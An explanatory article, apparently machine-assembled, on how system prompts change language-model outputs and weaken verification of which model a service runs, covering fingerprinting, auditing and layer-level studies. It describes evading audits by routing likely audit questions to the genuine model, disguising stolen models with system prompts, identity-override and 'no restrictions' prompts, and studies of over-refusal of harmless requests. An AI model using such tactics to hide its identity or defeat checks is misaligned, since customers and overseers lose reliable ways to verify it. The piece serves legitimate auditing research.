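# How System Prompts Change Language Model Outputs and Complicate Output-Based Verification

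## What is a system prompt, and what does output-based verification check?

A system prompt is text placed before the user's message in a language model's input to set the model's role, tone, format or limits. Companies use system prompts to turn a general-purpose model into a tutor, a coding assistant or a customer-service agent, and users usually never see them. Output-based verification checks a claim about a model, such as which model a service runs, using only the model's responses. The same model responds differently under different system prompts, so a verifier who compares responses may be measuring the effect of the prompt.

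### How a language model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Key Concepts*, Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". In English, a token covers roughly three or four characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

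The picking step has a setting called temperature, T. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives the next token a 0.8 probability of being "Paris" and a 0.2 probability of being "The". At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. At T = 0, by convention, the software always picks the most probable token. At any higher temperature each response is a random draw, so a verifier needs many responses to learn what the model tends to do.

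After its first training, a language model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions paired with the responses they want, often over several turns of conversation. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. It still works by continuing text. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

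### One question, two token sequences

A program that queries a chat model sends a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant). The chat template, a short piece of code that comes with the model, joins the messages into one sequence and adds control tokens to mark where each begins and ends. The template for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is public, in Hugging Face's *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, so anyone can work out exactly what that model receives.

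When the system prompt is empty and the user asks "What is the capital of France?", the model receives a sequence with three parts. The first is an opening marker, the word "system", a line break, a closing marker, and a line break. The second is an opening marker, the word "user", a line break, the question, a closing marker, and a line break. The third is an opening marker, the word "assistant", and a line break. Whatever the model adds after this is the answer. Without the third part, the model may continue writing the user's message, according to the Hugging Face guide.

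*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes running its own test with seven system prompts, including "You are an AI assistant that always answers with the prefix, 'ANSWER:'". Adding this prompt to the earlier example inserts the sentence between the first line break and the first closing marker and leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged. The user's six words and the model's weights are the same, but a response that would have begun with "Paris" or "The capital" now very probably begins with "ANSWER:".

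An empty system prompt is different from a missing one, though the two are easy to confuse. If the program sends no system message, the Qwen2.5 template inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." This is a default system prompt, text that a template or a service inserts when nobody has supplied any. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, defaults are common because they help a model answer questions like "Who are you?". However, the later edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts* states that Alibaba dropped the default with Qwen3. Other model families also differ. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the software for LLaDA-8B adds nothing, while the software for Dream-7B silently adds "You are a helpful assistant."

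So "no system prompt" can mean at least two different inputs. The system text can also change without anyone editing an instruction. When a developer gives Qwen2.5 access to a tool such as web search, the template adds the tool's description to the system block. The markup also varies between models. Hugging Face's guide shows two chat models, both built on Mistral-7B, that mark the user's message with different tokens, and says that the wrong tokens would make either model perform drastically worse. A host that ran the right weights with the wrong template could easily look like a host that had swapped in a worse model.

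### What "meta-prompt" means

Russinovich and colleagues call their seven texts meta-prompts, which in work on recognising models is another name for system prompts. Other papers use the word differently. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) used "metaprompt" for a wrapper around a question, as short as the phrase "This problem asks us to", that leads the model to set out a solution step by step. More recent work uses it for a prompt that produces other prompts. In *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* (2023), meta-prompts can generate and refine prompts, and in *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025), a meta prompt instructs a model to analyse the failures of a system prompt and write a better one. "System prompt" is the better term for the text in front of the user's question because it doesn't have these other meanings.

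### Who writes the text, and who can see it

Several parties can add layers to a system prompt, as *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes. The model's developer supplies a foundation. A company that builds an application appends its own instructions, which might restrict the model to healthy recipes. Some products let users add personal preferences, and memory functions carry over details from earlier conversations. With openly available models, the hosting provider runs the template and can therefore change the default prompt. Each party typically sees only its own contribution, and Neumann and colleagues point out that in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the whole prompt.

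System prompts are close to universal. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, write that every commercial deployment begins with one. That is probably a slight overstatement, since a company can sell access to Qwen3 through a bare interface and add nothing, but it holds for consumer products. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. The 155 prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, though their lengths varied widely, and the 108 for coding agents averaged 3,878. With a chat prompt of average length, the question about France would make up about 0.1% of the input. Patsakis and colleagues used a classifier that assigned some 58% of the words to instructions about tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy. It was right on only 35 of 48 sample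 passages, so the shares are rough, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if many passages were misclassified.

In *AISPA* (2026), an audit of the system prompts of 88 commercial products, Lin, Zhu and colleagues report two reasons developers give for keeping these prompts secret, and accept them in part. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to craft inputs that override the instructions, and it protects design work from competitors. Most platforms also instruct the model to conceal the prompt, according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026). Neumann and colleagues cite a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggests to its customers, which tells the model to decline requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". A verifier therefore learns little by asking the model for its system prompt.

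A published system prompt may be only part of the model's real input. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models, and Patsakis and colleagues matched five of them with leaked versions. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked file contained most of the published text word for word, and the extra text was mostly tool instructions. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the leaked files are complete or genuine. If they are roughly accurate, a verifier who loaded the published prompt into a reference copy of the model would be missing about 17,000 words of the real input on average.

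### The comparison a verifier actually makes

Write s for the system prompt, x for the user's question and y for a response. The output distribution p(y | s, x) is the probability that the model gives response y to the full input made up of s and x, at given sampling settings. Because the model produces one token at a time, this probability is a product:

p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) × …

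The system prompt, s, appears in every factor. Here, s must cover everything in the input that the user did not write, including defaults, tool descriptions and the contributions of every layer.

The verifier chooses x and keeps it fixed. As a reference, the verifier has a collection of responses that the model in question gave to x under some system prompt s₀, often the default or none. The service under test answers the same x under its own system prompt s, which the verifier does not know. The verifier can then compare p(y | s, x) from the service with p(y | s₀, x) from the reference. If the model is the same and s equals s₀, the two distributions agree. If they disagree, the model, the system prompt, or both may differ, and the verifier cannot tell which from the disagreement alone.

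Suppose that under s₀ a model begins its answer to the question about France with "Paris" in 70 of 100 runs and with "The capital" in the other 30. A service running the same model under the "ANSWER:" instruction might open with "Paris" in none of 100 runs. A verifier who compares opening words would then find a larger gap than many real model substitutions would produce. Usama and Chang tested 17 models on the same 100 queries under 20 system prompts and a no-prompt baseline, and found that responses shift by amounts that depend on the kind of instruction.

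Formal treatments often leave out the system prompt, s. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) define an honest provider as one for which P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x that the auditor might draw, where "spec" is the advertised model. This works if the auditor controls the whole input, because s is then part of x. But if the provider adds its own instruction, even a request to be courteous, the definition read literally makes the provider dishonest. A definition that allowed such additions would have to count every legitimate configuration of the right model as honest. Honesty would then be what statisticians call a composite null hypothesis.

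### Three claims that people test by outputs

A company that suspects a rival of stealing its weights and selling access to them, perhaps after further training, may want to verify the claim "This model is derived from mine." In the setting Russinovich and colleagues study, the owner has trained secret question-and-answer pairs into the model beforehand (a planted fingerprint) and can send questions to the suspect model and read its answers. Whoever took the model controls the system prompt s and has a strong incentive to choose one that disguises the model.

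A customer, by contrast, wants to know whether the service runs the advertised model. Cai and colleagues list the motives for substituting another. A provider that charges for Llama-3.1-405B could save money by serving the 70B version or a copy stored at lower precision, and could also reroute requests when demand is high. The customer typically has a trusted copy of the advertised model to compare against, but an honest provider may well have added a system prompt for ordinary commercial reasons.

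The remaining claim, that a model has not changed since some earlier date, matters to researchers who need repeatable results and to companies that have built on a particular behaviour. Cai and colleagues cite earlier studies that tracked changes in commercial services, including 2023 work on drift in ChatGPT. The reference is then the service's own past output, so s₀ is whatever system prompt the provider used at the time, which the verifier may never have known. This is a problem because system prompts change. Patsakis and colleagues compared successive versions for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok and found that thousands of words changed from one release to the next.

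### False-alarm rate and power

Any such test raises some false alarms and misses some real cases. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest deployments that it flags. Its power is the share of real substitutions or changes that it detects, or the share of stolen copies when an owner is looking for those.

Suppose 200 services advertise the same model, but 20 of them serve a cheaper one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power flags 9 of the 180 honest services and 16 of the 20 dishonest ones, so 16 of its 25 accusations are right. If 40 of the honest services then add a system prompt that changes their responses enough to trip the test every time, the test flags those 40 and 5% of the other 140. That makes 47 honest services, along with the same 16 dishonest ones. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%, and about three-quarters of the accusations are wrong.

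Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, most often at 5%, and then measure the test's power, which can be very low. When Cai and colleagues compared samples of text to distinguish smaller models from lower-precision copies of the same models, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. With a 5% false-alarm rate, power of 0.05 means the test flags a dishonest provider no more often than an honest one.

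Russinovich and colleagues calculate much better theoretical error rates for identifying stolen models. The owner asks a suspect model ten secret questions and claims it as a copy if at least two responses begin with the expected words. If a true copy gives the expected response to each question with probability 0.9, the test detects it with probability above 0.9999. If an unrelated model gives an expected response by chance once in a thousand tries, the false-alarm rate is about 4.5 in 100,000. Both figures assume that the ten questions are independent. But a system prompt that puts "ANSWER:" in front of every response affects all ten, so the copy can fail every question unless the owner has trained the fingerprint to withstand such prompts.

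An unfamiliar system prompt causes different errors depending on the claim being checked. An owner looking for copies of a model treats matching responses as evidence of copying, so the prompt mostly reduces the test's power to detect copies. A customer checking an advertised model, or a researcher checking whether a model has changed, treats differing responses as evidence of a different model, so the prompt produces false alarms.

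## How far does a system prompt change a model's output, and by what mechanism?

A one-sentence system prompt can change much of the wording of a model's answers. Usama and Chang measured this effect in 17 instruction-tuned models with publicly available weights and between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They wrote four system prompts in each of five categories. The minimal prompts included "You are an AI." and an empty string. Persona prompts gave the model a character, such as "a grumpy old man who hates technology". Format prompts specified the form of the answer. One told the model to start with "ANSWER:", which is close to a prompt that Russinovich and colleagues used. Domain prompts named a specialist, such as a cardiologist or a constitutional lawyer. Three of the safety prompts told the model to be cautious or to refuse harmful requests, and the fourth told it that it had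 no restrictions.

Usama and Chang ran the same 100 queries under every system prompt, covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. They cut responses off at 200 tokens. They also used greedy decoding (temperature 0), so almost any difference between a model's responses to the same query comes from the system prompt.

### How much of the wording changes

Usama and Chang compared responses with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share. It uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of each text gives two fractions, and ROUGE-L is usually their harmonic mean. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. For each model, Usama and Chang defined the behavioural effect size as 1 minus the average ROUGE-L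 over all 190 pairs of system prompts.

OLMo-2-7B had the largest effect size, 0.683. SmolLM2-1.7B had 0.493, and the lowest reported value was 0.449. These effect sizes mean that when the same model answered the same question under two different system prompts, its answers had an average ROUGE-L of about 0.32 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.51 for SmolLM2-1.7B.

The average includes pairs of very different prompts. One prompt demands JSON and another demands iambic pentameter, so their answers could hardly share much wording. A verifier's comparison involves only two prompts, which may be much more alike. Usama and Chang found that answers resembled each other more when the two prompts came from the same category. They didn't compare different models under the same system prompt, so their figures can't show whether changing the prompt alters the wording more than changing the model does.

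ROUGE-L also does not measure meaning. If the first answer is "The capital of France is Paris", then "Paris is the capital of France" shares a four-word sequence with it and scores 0.67. "The capital of France is Lyon" is wrong, but it shares a five-word sequence and scores 0.83. A large effect size therefore shows that the wording changed, but not whether the content did.

### Length and layout

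Response length is easier to interpret than word overlap, though it varies considerably by chance. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B 16 times on each question in a large set, at temperature 0.8. Response lengths differed from their median by about 22 tokens on average for a typical programming question and about 35 for a typical chat question. Some questions occasionally produced much longer answers. In 100 runs of one mathematics question, the longest was 2.9 times the median.

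Wang and colleagues ran a Qwen2.5 model on 500 programming tasks, eight times each with a fixed system prompt and eight times each without it. The prompt typically shortened the responses and often made their lengths less variable. The experiment covered only one model and one prompt, and the paper gives no average size for either change. The runs without the fixed prompt may also have had a system prompt, because Qwen2.5's chat template inserts a default one when the system message is left out. In that case, the experiment compared two system prompts.

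Other prompts make answers longer. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) gave 24 questions to the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three conditions. The first had no system prompt. The second had a system prompt that described the user, for instance as someone with ADHD or dyslexia who prefers a certain layout. The third added explicit directives, such as to use headings and lists, break tasks into steps, and not advise the user to act "normal". With four user profiles, this produced 576 responses, all at temperature 0.

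Under the full set of directives, responses grew by about 84 tokens (22%) and gained an average of 2.2 headings, and each numbered step grew by about 13 words. The user description alone produced a little under half of the extra length and about two-thirds of the extra headings. Hedges such as "maybe" and "could" fell from about two per response to fewer than 0.5 under both system prompts, and emojis rose from almost none to about one per response.

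Gupta and Buryi distinguish surface changes, meaning tone and hedging, from structural ones, such as headings and the detail of each step, and conclude that the adaptation is structural. That conclusion holds under their definitions, but when a system prompt demands headings and the model adds them, the presentation of the answer has changed and the advice under the headings could be the same. The share of lines written as list items hardly changed, although the directives also asked for lists.

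### Does the content change too?

Gupta and Buryi also measured one aspect of the advice itself. Two language models scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it encouraged the user to hide neurodivergent traits. Without a system prompt, Claude's average was 0.56 and GPT-5's was 0.78. Describing the user changed almost nothing, with averages of 0.58 and 0.76. Adding the directives reduced them to 0.31 and 0.50. (Another passage of the paper gives 0.29 and 0.40, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

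One question came from a user whose boss wanted them to "read the room" in meetings, and who asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models explained how, but with the directives, both rejected that goal and suggested ways to work out what the boss meant, because the system prompt explicitly ruled out the usual advice. A reader would notice this change even with the headings and emojis removed. The user description had no such effect, though it did change length, layout and tone.

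Refusals show a similar difference between personas and direct instructions. Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a paper on this problem, found in preliminary tests that changing only the system prompt could substantially raise or lower the refusal rate. Its prompts addressed refusal directly, for example by telling the model to put safety before helpfulness.

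Personas seem to matter less. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability on 16 models. They used three text-classification tasks and nine paraphrases of each prompt so they could separate the effect of the persona from the effects of model, task and wording. Some personas increased false refusals in some models, but personas affected refusal rates less in more capable models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas.

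Expressed opinions are more sensitive to the prompt. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 responses from six models to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. The answers depended on both the persona in the prompt and the required answer format. Personas defined by gender, political orientation or class changed the answers more than other personas did. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work also found that a model's apparent politics can differ between multiple-choice and open questions. So a changed answer to a survey question may reflect the persona, the answer format, or both.

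To isolate a persona's effect, an experimenter also needs a neutral baseline, and it isn't obvious what counts as one. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which examines environmental attitudes, compares its 11 roles with two baselines, no role and "helpful assistant". *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) includes an explicitly centrist persona among its conditions, because an instruction to be centrist could shift a model's answers too.

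A persona may have less influence when the input is long. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) combined eight personas with inputs of 100 to 900 tokens. The effect on the output distribution weakened as the input grew, and above 800 tokens the shift was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the effect had vanished, because a test can miss a real shift if the sample is too small. The result is also weak evidence about commercial chat products, where thousands of words of instructions usually come before a short question.

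The evidence on how system prompts affect accuracy is thin. According to Gupta and Buryi, *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that some demographic personas greatly affect how well models reason. That work used older models, and the later finding on refusals gives reason to doubt that the effect is as large in newer ones. Instructions about style can also affect quality. *BenchOverflow* (2026) found that a reminder to be concise made output length easier to control, but also turned some "perfect" answers into "partial" ones for several models, including Qwen-3-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models still answered the question but left out supporting detail. A customer who compared the service's answers with those of a reference copy might conclude that the service was running a cheaper model.

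In general, almost any system prompt readily changes the form of a model's output, while the content changes most when the prompt addresses it directly. Assigning or describing a character has weaker and less consistent effects on content other than opinions.

### From the system prompt to the answer

Inside a language model, every token in the sequence has a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The model updates these vectors in a stack of layers. SmolLM2-1.7B has 24 layers and LLaMA-3.1-70B has 80. In each layer, a step called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it:

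output at position t = a(t, 1) × v(1) + a(t, 2) × v(2) + … + a(t, t) × v(t)

Here v(j) is information that the layer derives from the vector at position j. The weights a(t, j) are positive and sum to one, and the layer calculates them afresh for each input from how well the vectors at t and j match. (Real models run many such averages side by side in each layer.)

The system prompt comes first, so its tokens are included in this sum for every token of the question and answer. If they receive 30% of the weight at some position, they supply 30% of the average there. The next layer starts from vectors that already carry this influence, including those for the user's own words. By the last layer, the vector for "France" in "What is the capital of France?" can differ depending on whether the model is instructed to answer as a chef or as a lawyer. The model calculates the next token's probabilities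 from the last layer's vector at the end of the sequence.

Attention lets the system prompt influence the answer, and training determines how. Any language model tends to continue a text in keeping with its opening, so a description of a Shakespearean actor makes archaic words more probable even without special training. Developers strengthen this tendency by including system prompts in instruction training and favouring responses that comply. This adjusts the weights so that, for example, "Respond only in bullet points" strongly raises the probability that the first token is a bullet. Usama and Chang tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't separate the effect of instruction training from that of the general tendency.

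The system prompt's influence compounds because the model's own output becomes part of its input. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) describe generation as a tree in which each token chooses a branch. Two responses that reach the same word by different paths may therefore still continue differently. If a system prompt changes the first word from "Paris" to "The", the rest of the sentence has to change too, even if the prompt has no further effect.

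Small effects per token are enough to make most long answers diverge. Suppose that, under greedy decoding, a system prompt changes the preferred token at 1% of positions, each independently. The chance that a 200-token response stays the same is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The other 87% of responses diverge somewhere, and after that point the two texts may share little wording. This helps explain how effects measured by word overlap can be large even when the answers mean much the same.

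A system prompt can determine whether a model refuses by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens, because a model that has begun with "I'm sorry, but" will seldom go on to answer the question. The method in *Please refuse to answer me!* uses this by comparing next-token probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt to extract the prompt's effect on the tokens that begin a refusal. It then subtracts that effect during generation to make refusals less frequent, or adds it to make them more frequent.

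### What changes inside the model

Usama and Chang also asked which layers a system prompt alters. They passed the same query through a model with and without the prompt and compared the vectors in each layer. For this they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of vectors. Let X be a table with one row per token that holds the vectors from one run, and let Y hold the corresponding vectors from the other run. After subtracting each column's average, CKA is

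CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In effect, the formula records how similar each token's vector is to every other token's vector, does this once for each run, and compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means that the patterns match, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Rotating all the vectors together, or doubling them all, leaves CKA unchanged.

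They averaged the score over the 100 queries and counted a layer as altered if the average fell below 0.95. The share of altered layers is the prompt's penetration depth. To check the threshold, they compared data from identical prompts, which gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is about 16 standard deviations below that average, which is ample, though the paper reports 300, a number its own figures don't support.

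Penetration depended strongly on the kind of instruction. These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Category | Example | Altered layers (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | "Limit all responses to exactly 3 sentences." | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
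| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | "Respond to the user." | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

The percentages depend on the threshold. For OLMo-2-7B, overall penetration is 54.5% at a threshold of 0.90, 68.8% at 0.95 and 81.8% at 0.99. The ranking of the models barely changes across this range. Prompt length doesn't explain the order of the categories, since the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8.

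The "persona" and "domain" categories overlap, since "You are a physics professor at MIT" assigns a character as much as "You are a kindergarten teacher" does. The difference is that most of the persona prompts demand a distinctive writing style, sometimes explicitly. Among these, the Shakespearean actor prompt reached 61.2% of layers and the kindergarten teacher prompt only 36.2%. Usama and Chang suggest that penetration grows with the distance from the model's usual style. This is tentative, with only four prompts in each category, but it agrees with Gupta and Buryi's finding that explicit directives change answers more than a description does.

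Models differed even more than prompts, with overall penetration ranging from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. In the Qwen family, penetration rose with size but levelled off, reaching 18.8% at 14 billion parameters and only 20.1% at 72 billion. In Meta's LLaMA family, it rose from 35.7% at 3 billion to 64.2% at 70 billion. Chat templates may explain some of this contrast. If the baseline runs omitted the system message, Qwen's template would have inserted its default prompt, so adding a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." would have changed little. Usama and Chang acknowledge that differences between templates make comparisons across models less reliable.

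### Shallow changes can still matter

Safety prompts altered about as few layers as minimal ones, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The pattern held in the larger models. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. Usama and Chang infer that a model registers a safety instruction without acting on it deeply, and offer this as a reason users can so often bypass such instructions.

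A probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category of the system prompt from the change in one layer's vectors, supports the first half of that claim. It was right 97.8% of the time on average and at least 85% of the time in every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. So information about a safety prompt is present throughout the model, even where CKA hardly changes.

The second half is weaker, because CKA responds very little to small changes. Usama and Chang prove this themselves. If a system prompt turns X into X + E, then

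1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms

The terms proportional to E cancel in the fraction, which leaves a bound that depends on the square of E. A change half as large can therefore lower CKA by only about a quarter as much. A small change can still have a large effect if it is in the right direction. Usama and Chang cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors controls refusal. A safety prompt could push the vectors slightly in that direction, turn an answer into a refusal and leave CKA above 0.95 in almost every layer. This would reconcile the low penetration of safety prompts with the large swings in refusal rates that *Please refuse to answer me!* found.

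Usama and Chang also found that the instruction "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." altered the layers in almost the same pattern as the restrictive safety prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the two kinds of instruction use identical pathways, but the correlation shows only that the same layers change by corresponding amounts. CKA doesn't record the direction of a change, so the two instructions could push the model's answers in opposite directions and still produce this result.

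Across the 17 models, deeper penetration went with larger changes in wording (rank correlation 0.761). But penetration varied 19-fold between models, while the effect size varied only about 1.5-fold. SmolLM2-1.7B had 4.2% of its layers altered, yet its answers overlapped by only about half on average. A verifier therefore can't assume that a model with shallow penetration will give stable outputs.

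Usama and Chang used activation patching to test whether the altered layers cause the altered text, which a correlation can't prove. They ran each model with a system prompt but replaced the vectors in five layers with those from a run without the prompt. They did this once for the five most altered layers (those with the lowest CKA) and once for the five least altered. Each time, they used ten Python programming questions and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most altered layers changed that share more, by a margin of at least 0.01. In the three largest models, it changed the share by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least altered layers.

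This is good evidence that the system prompt influences the output through the altered layers, since removing its influence there undoes part of its effect, but it is weaker evidence that those layers play a special role. Where CKA is near 1, the vectors with and without the prompt are often nearly the same, so swapping them could hardly change anything. Some models also had few altered layers. Qwen-2.5-1.5B had about one on average, so most of its five "most altered" layers had barely changed. The share of code-like lines is also a narrow measure, which doesn't show whether patching would restore an opinion or a fact.

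The study is a preprint, and most of its models date from 2024. The largest has 72 billion parameters, and Usama and Chang say they can't extrapolate to systems above 175 billion. All the prompts and queries were in English, and the system prompts were about 15 tokens long, while the chat products that Patsakis and colleagues examined use thousands of words. A prompt of that length combines a persona, format rules, safety rules and tool instructions, and the study's averages for single-sentence prompts don't show what the combination does.

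### Narrow distributions and visible shifts

The visibility of a system prompt change also depends on how varied the model's answers were before it, and instruction tuning makes answers less varied. Cheng and colleagues compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, they drew 100 responses to each of 100 prompts at temperature 1. They calculated the branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely choices the model has at each token. The branching factor is 1 if the model always picks the same next token, and 1.65 if the next token is "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "The" with probability 0.2.

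The branching factor fell in all 12 comparisons, but by very different amounts. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, it fell 6%, from 1.23 to 1.16. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, it fell 82% on sentence completion, from 9.49 to 1.71, and from 3.24 to 1.04 on coding. At a constant 1.04 choices per token, 100 tokens of code have only about 50 equally likely versions.

Narrower choices at each token don't always mean less variety overall. Instruction-tuned models tend to write longer responses, which have more places to branch. In story writing, uncertainty over whole responses rose by 29% for Gemma-3-12B and stayed about the same for Qwen3-8B, even though the branching factor fell sharply for both.

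A system prompt that changes a model's preferred answer should be easy to see when the model nearly always gives the same answer. This is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the system prompt, but a hypothetical example gives it qualified support. Suppose one model opens with "Paris" 95% of the time and "The" 5% of the time, while another splits evenly between them. If a system prompt multiplies the odds of "The" by 400, the share of "The" rises from 5% to about 95% in the first model, a larger shift than in the second, where it rises from 50% to nearly 100%.

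A weaker prompt instead changes the first model less than the second. If it multiplies the odds of "The" by 7, the word's share rises from 5% to 27% in the first model and from 50% to 88% in the second. At temperature 0, the first model would still open with "Paris" every time. So instruction tuning may well hide small effects of a system prompt and exaggerate large ones. When the prompt changes the preferred answer, ten responses are usually enough to notice, because a word that opened nine or ten of them without the prompt opens one or none with it.

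## Why do tests that expect a fixed answer fail under another system prompt?

An exact-match test passes only if the response equals, or begins with, a string fixed in advance. The probability of producing that string is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes to each token compound. If the expected answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99 given the tokens before it, the model produces the whole answer 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If a system prompt lowers each probability to 0.90, that falls to 0.5% (0.90⁵⁰).

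Shorter strings match more often. If five tokens each have a probability of 0.90, the whole string still appears 59% of the time. But a system prompt that changes the first token will make a string of any length fail almost always. If an instruction to begin with "ANSWER:" cuts the probability of the expected first token to 0.001, the probability of the whole string can't exceed 0.001, however likely the other tokens are.

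At temperature 0, the test depends only on whether every expected token is still the most probable one at its position. In practice, exact matching is unreliable even when the system prompt is the same. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several commercial services that host Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using greedy decoding, and the outputs never exactly matched those of their own local copies. Cai and colleagues attribute this to small irregularities in GPU arithmetic and differences between providers' software. A different default system prompt would have the same effect.

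### Asking the model what it is

The simplest fixed-answer test is to ask "Who are you?" and look for the right name in the reply. This often works when no system prompt interferes, because many developers train their models to give their name and maker. Cai and colleagues asked several models identity questions 500 times each and searched the replies for the model family or the developer. They repeated the test on Gemma2-9b-it, Mistral-7b-v3-Instruct and Qwen2-72B-Instruct with the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." Accuracy fell significantly for all three, though the paper doesn't give a figure for the drop.

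The override didn't always work. One reply read, "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI". A human reader would identify the model correctly from that reply, but a program that searches for "Meta" would still find a match.

Even a truthful name tells a customer little about whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model. The models' replies gave only the family and the developer. When Cai and colleagues asked directly about parameter count or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made up a value. A provider that served Llama-3.1-70B in place of the 405B version would pass a test that asks for the model's name, since both are Llama models from Meta.

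A bank that runs the advertised model as "Ava, your banking assistant" will also fail the identity test, even though it is an honest provider. And a correct answer may come from the system prompt rather than the weights. Qwen2.5's default prompt supplies the model's name and maker, so a different model with the same prompt could well give the same name.

A provider can also recognise public questions. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends likely audit questions to the genuine model and all other questions to a cheaper one. Secret questions make this much harder, and an owner worried about theft can prepare some before releasing the model.

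### Planting an answer in advance

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scheme of this kind for generative models. The owner writes ten secret keys, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The owner then briefly trains the model to respond to all ten with the same Japanese word, ハリネズミ (hedgehog). The training set has at most 60 examples, and fingerprinting a 13-billion-parameter model takes under a minute on one GPU. It is very unlikely that an ordinary user would type one of these keys or that an unrelated model would give that answer.

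For models behind an interface, Xu and colleagues recommend a version that presents the key as a dialogue. Its training examples all open with the same description of a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant, so in effect the model learns the secret answer under one system prompt.

Chain & Hash, the method that Russinovich and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, changes how the owner chooses the answers. The owner writes a set Q of ten questions and a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure", "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt". A cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, then assigns an answer to each question q:

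answer to q = entry number [hash(q, Q, R) mod 256] in R

Because the hash covers the whole question set, changing one question reassigns the answers to all ten. The owner can't choose the answers freely, so it should be hard to present the existing outputs of someone else's model as a fingerprint.

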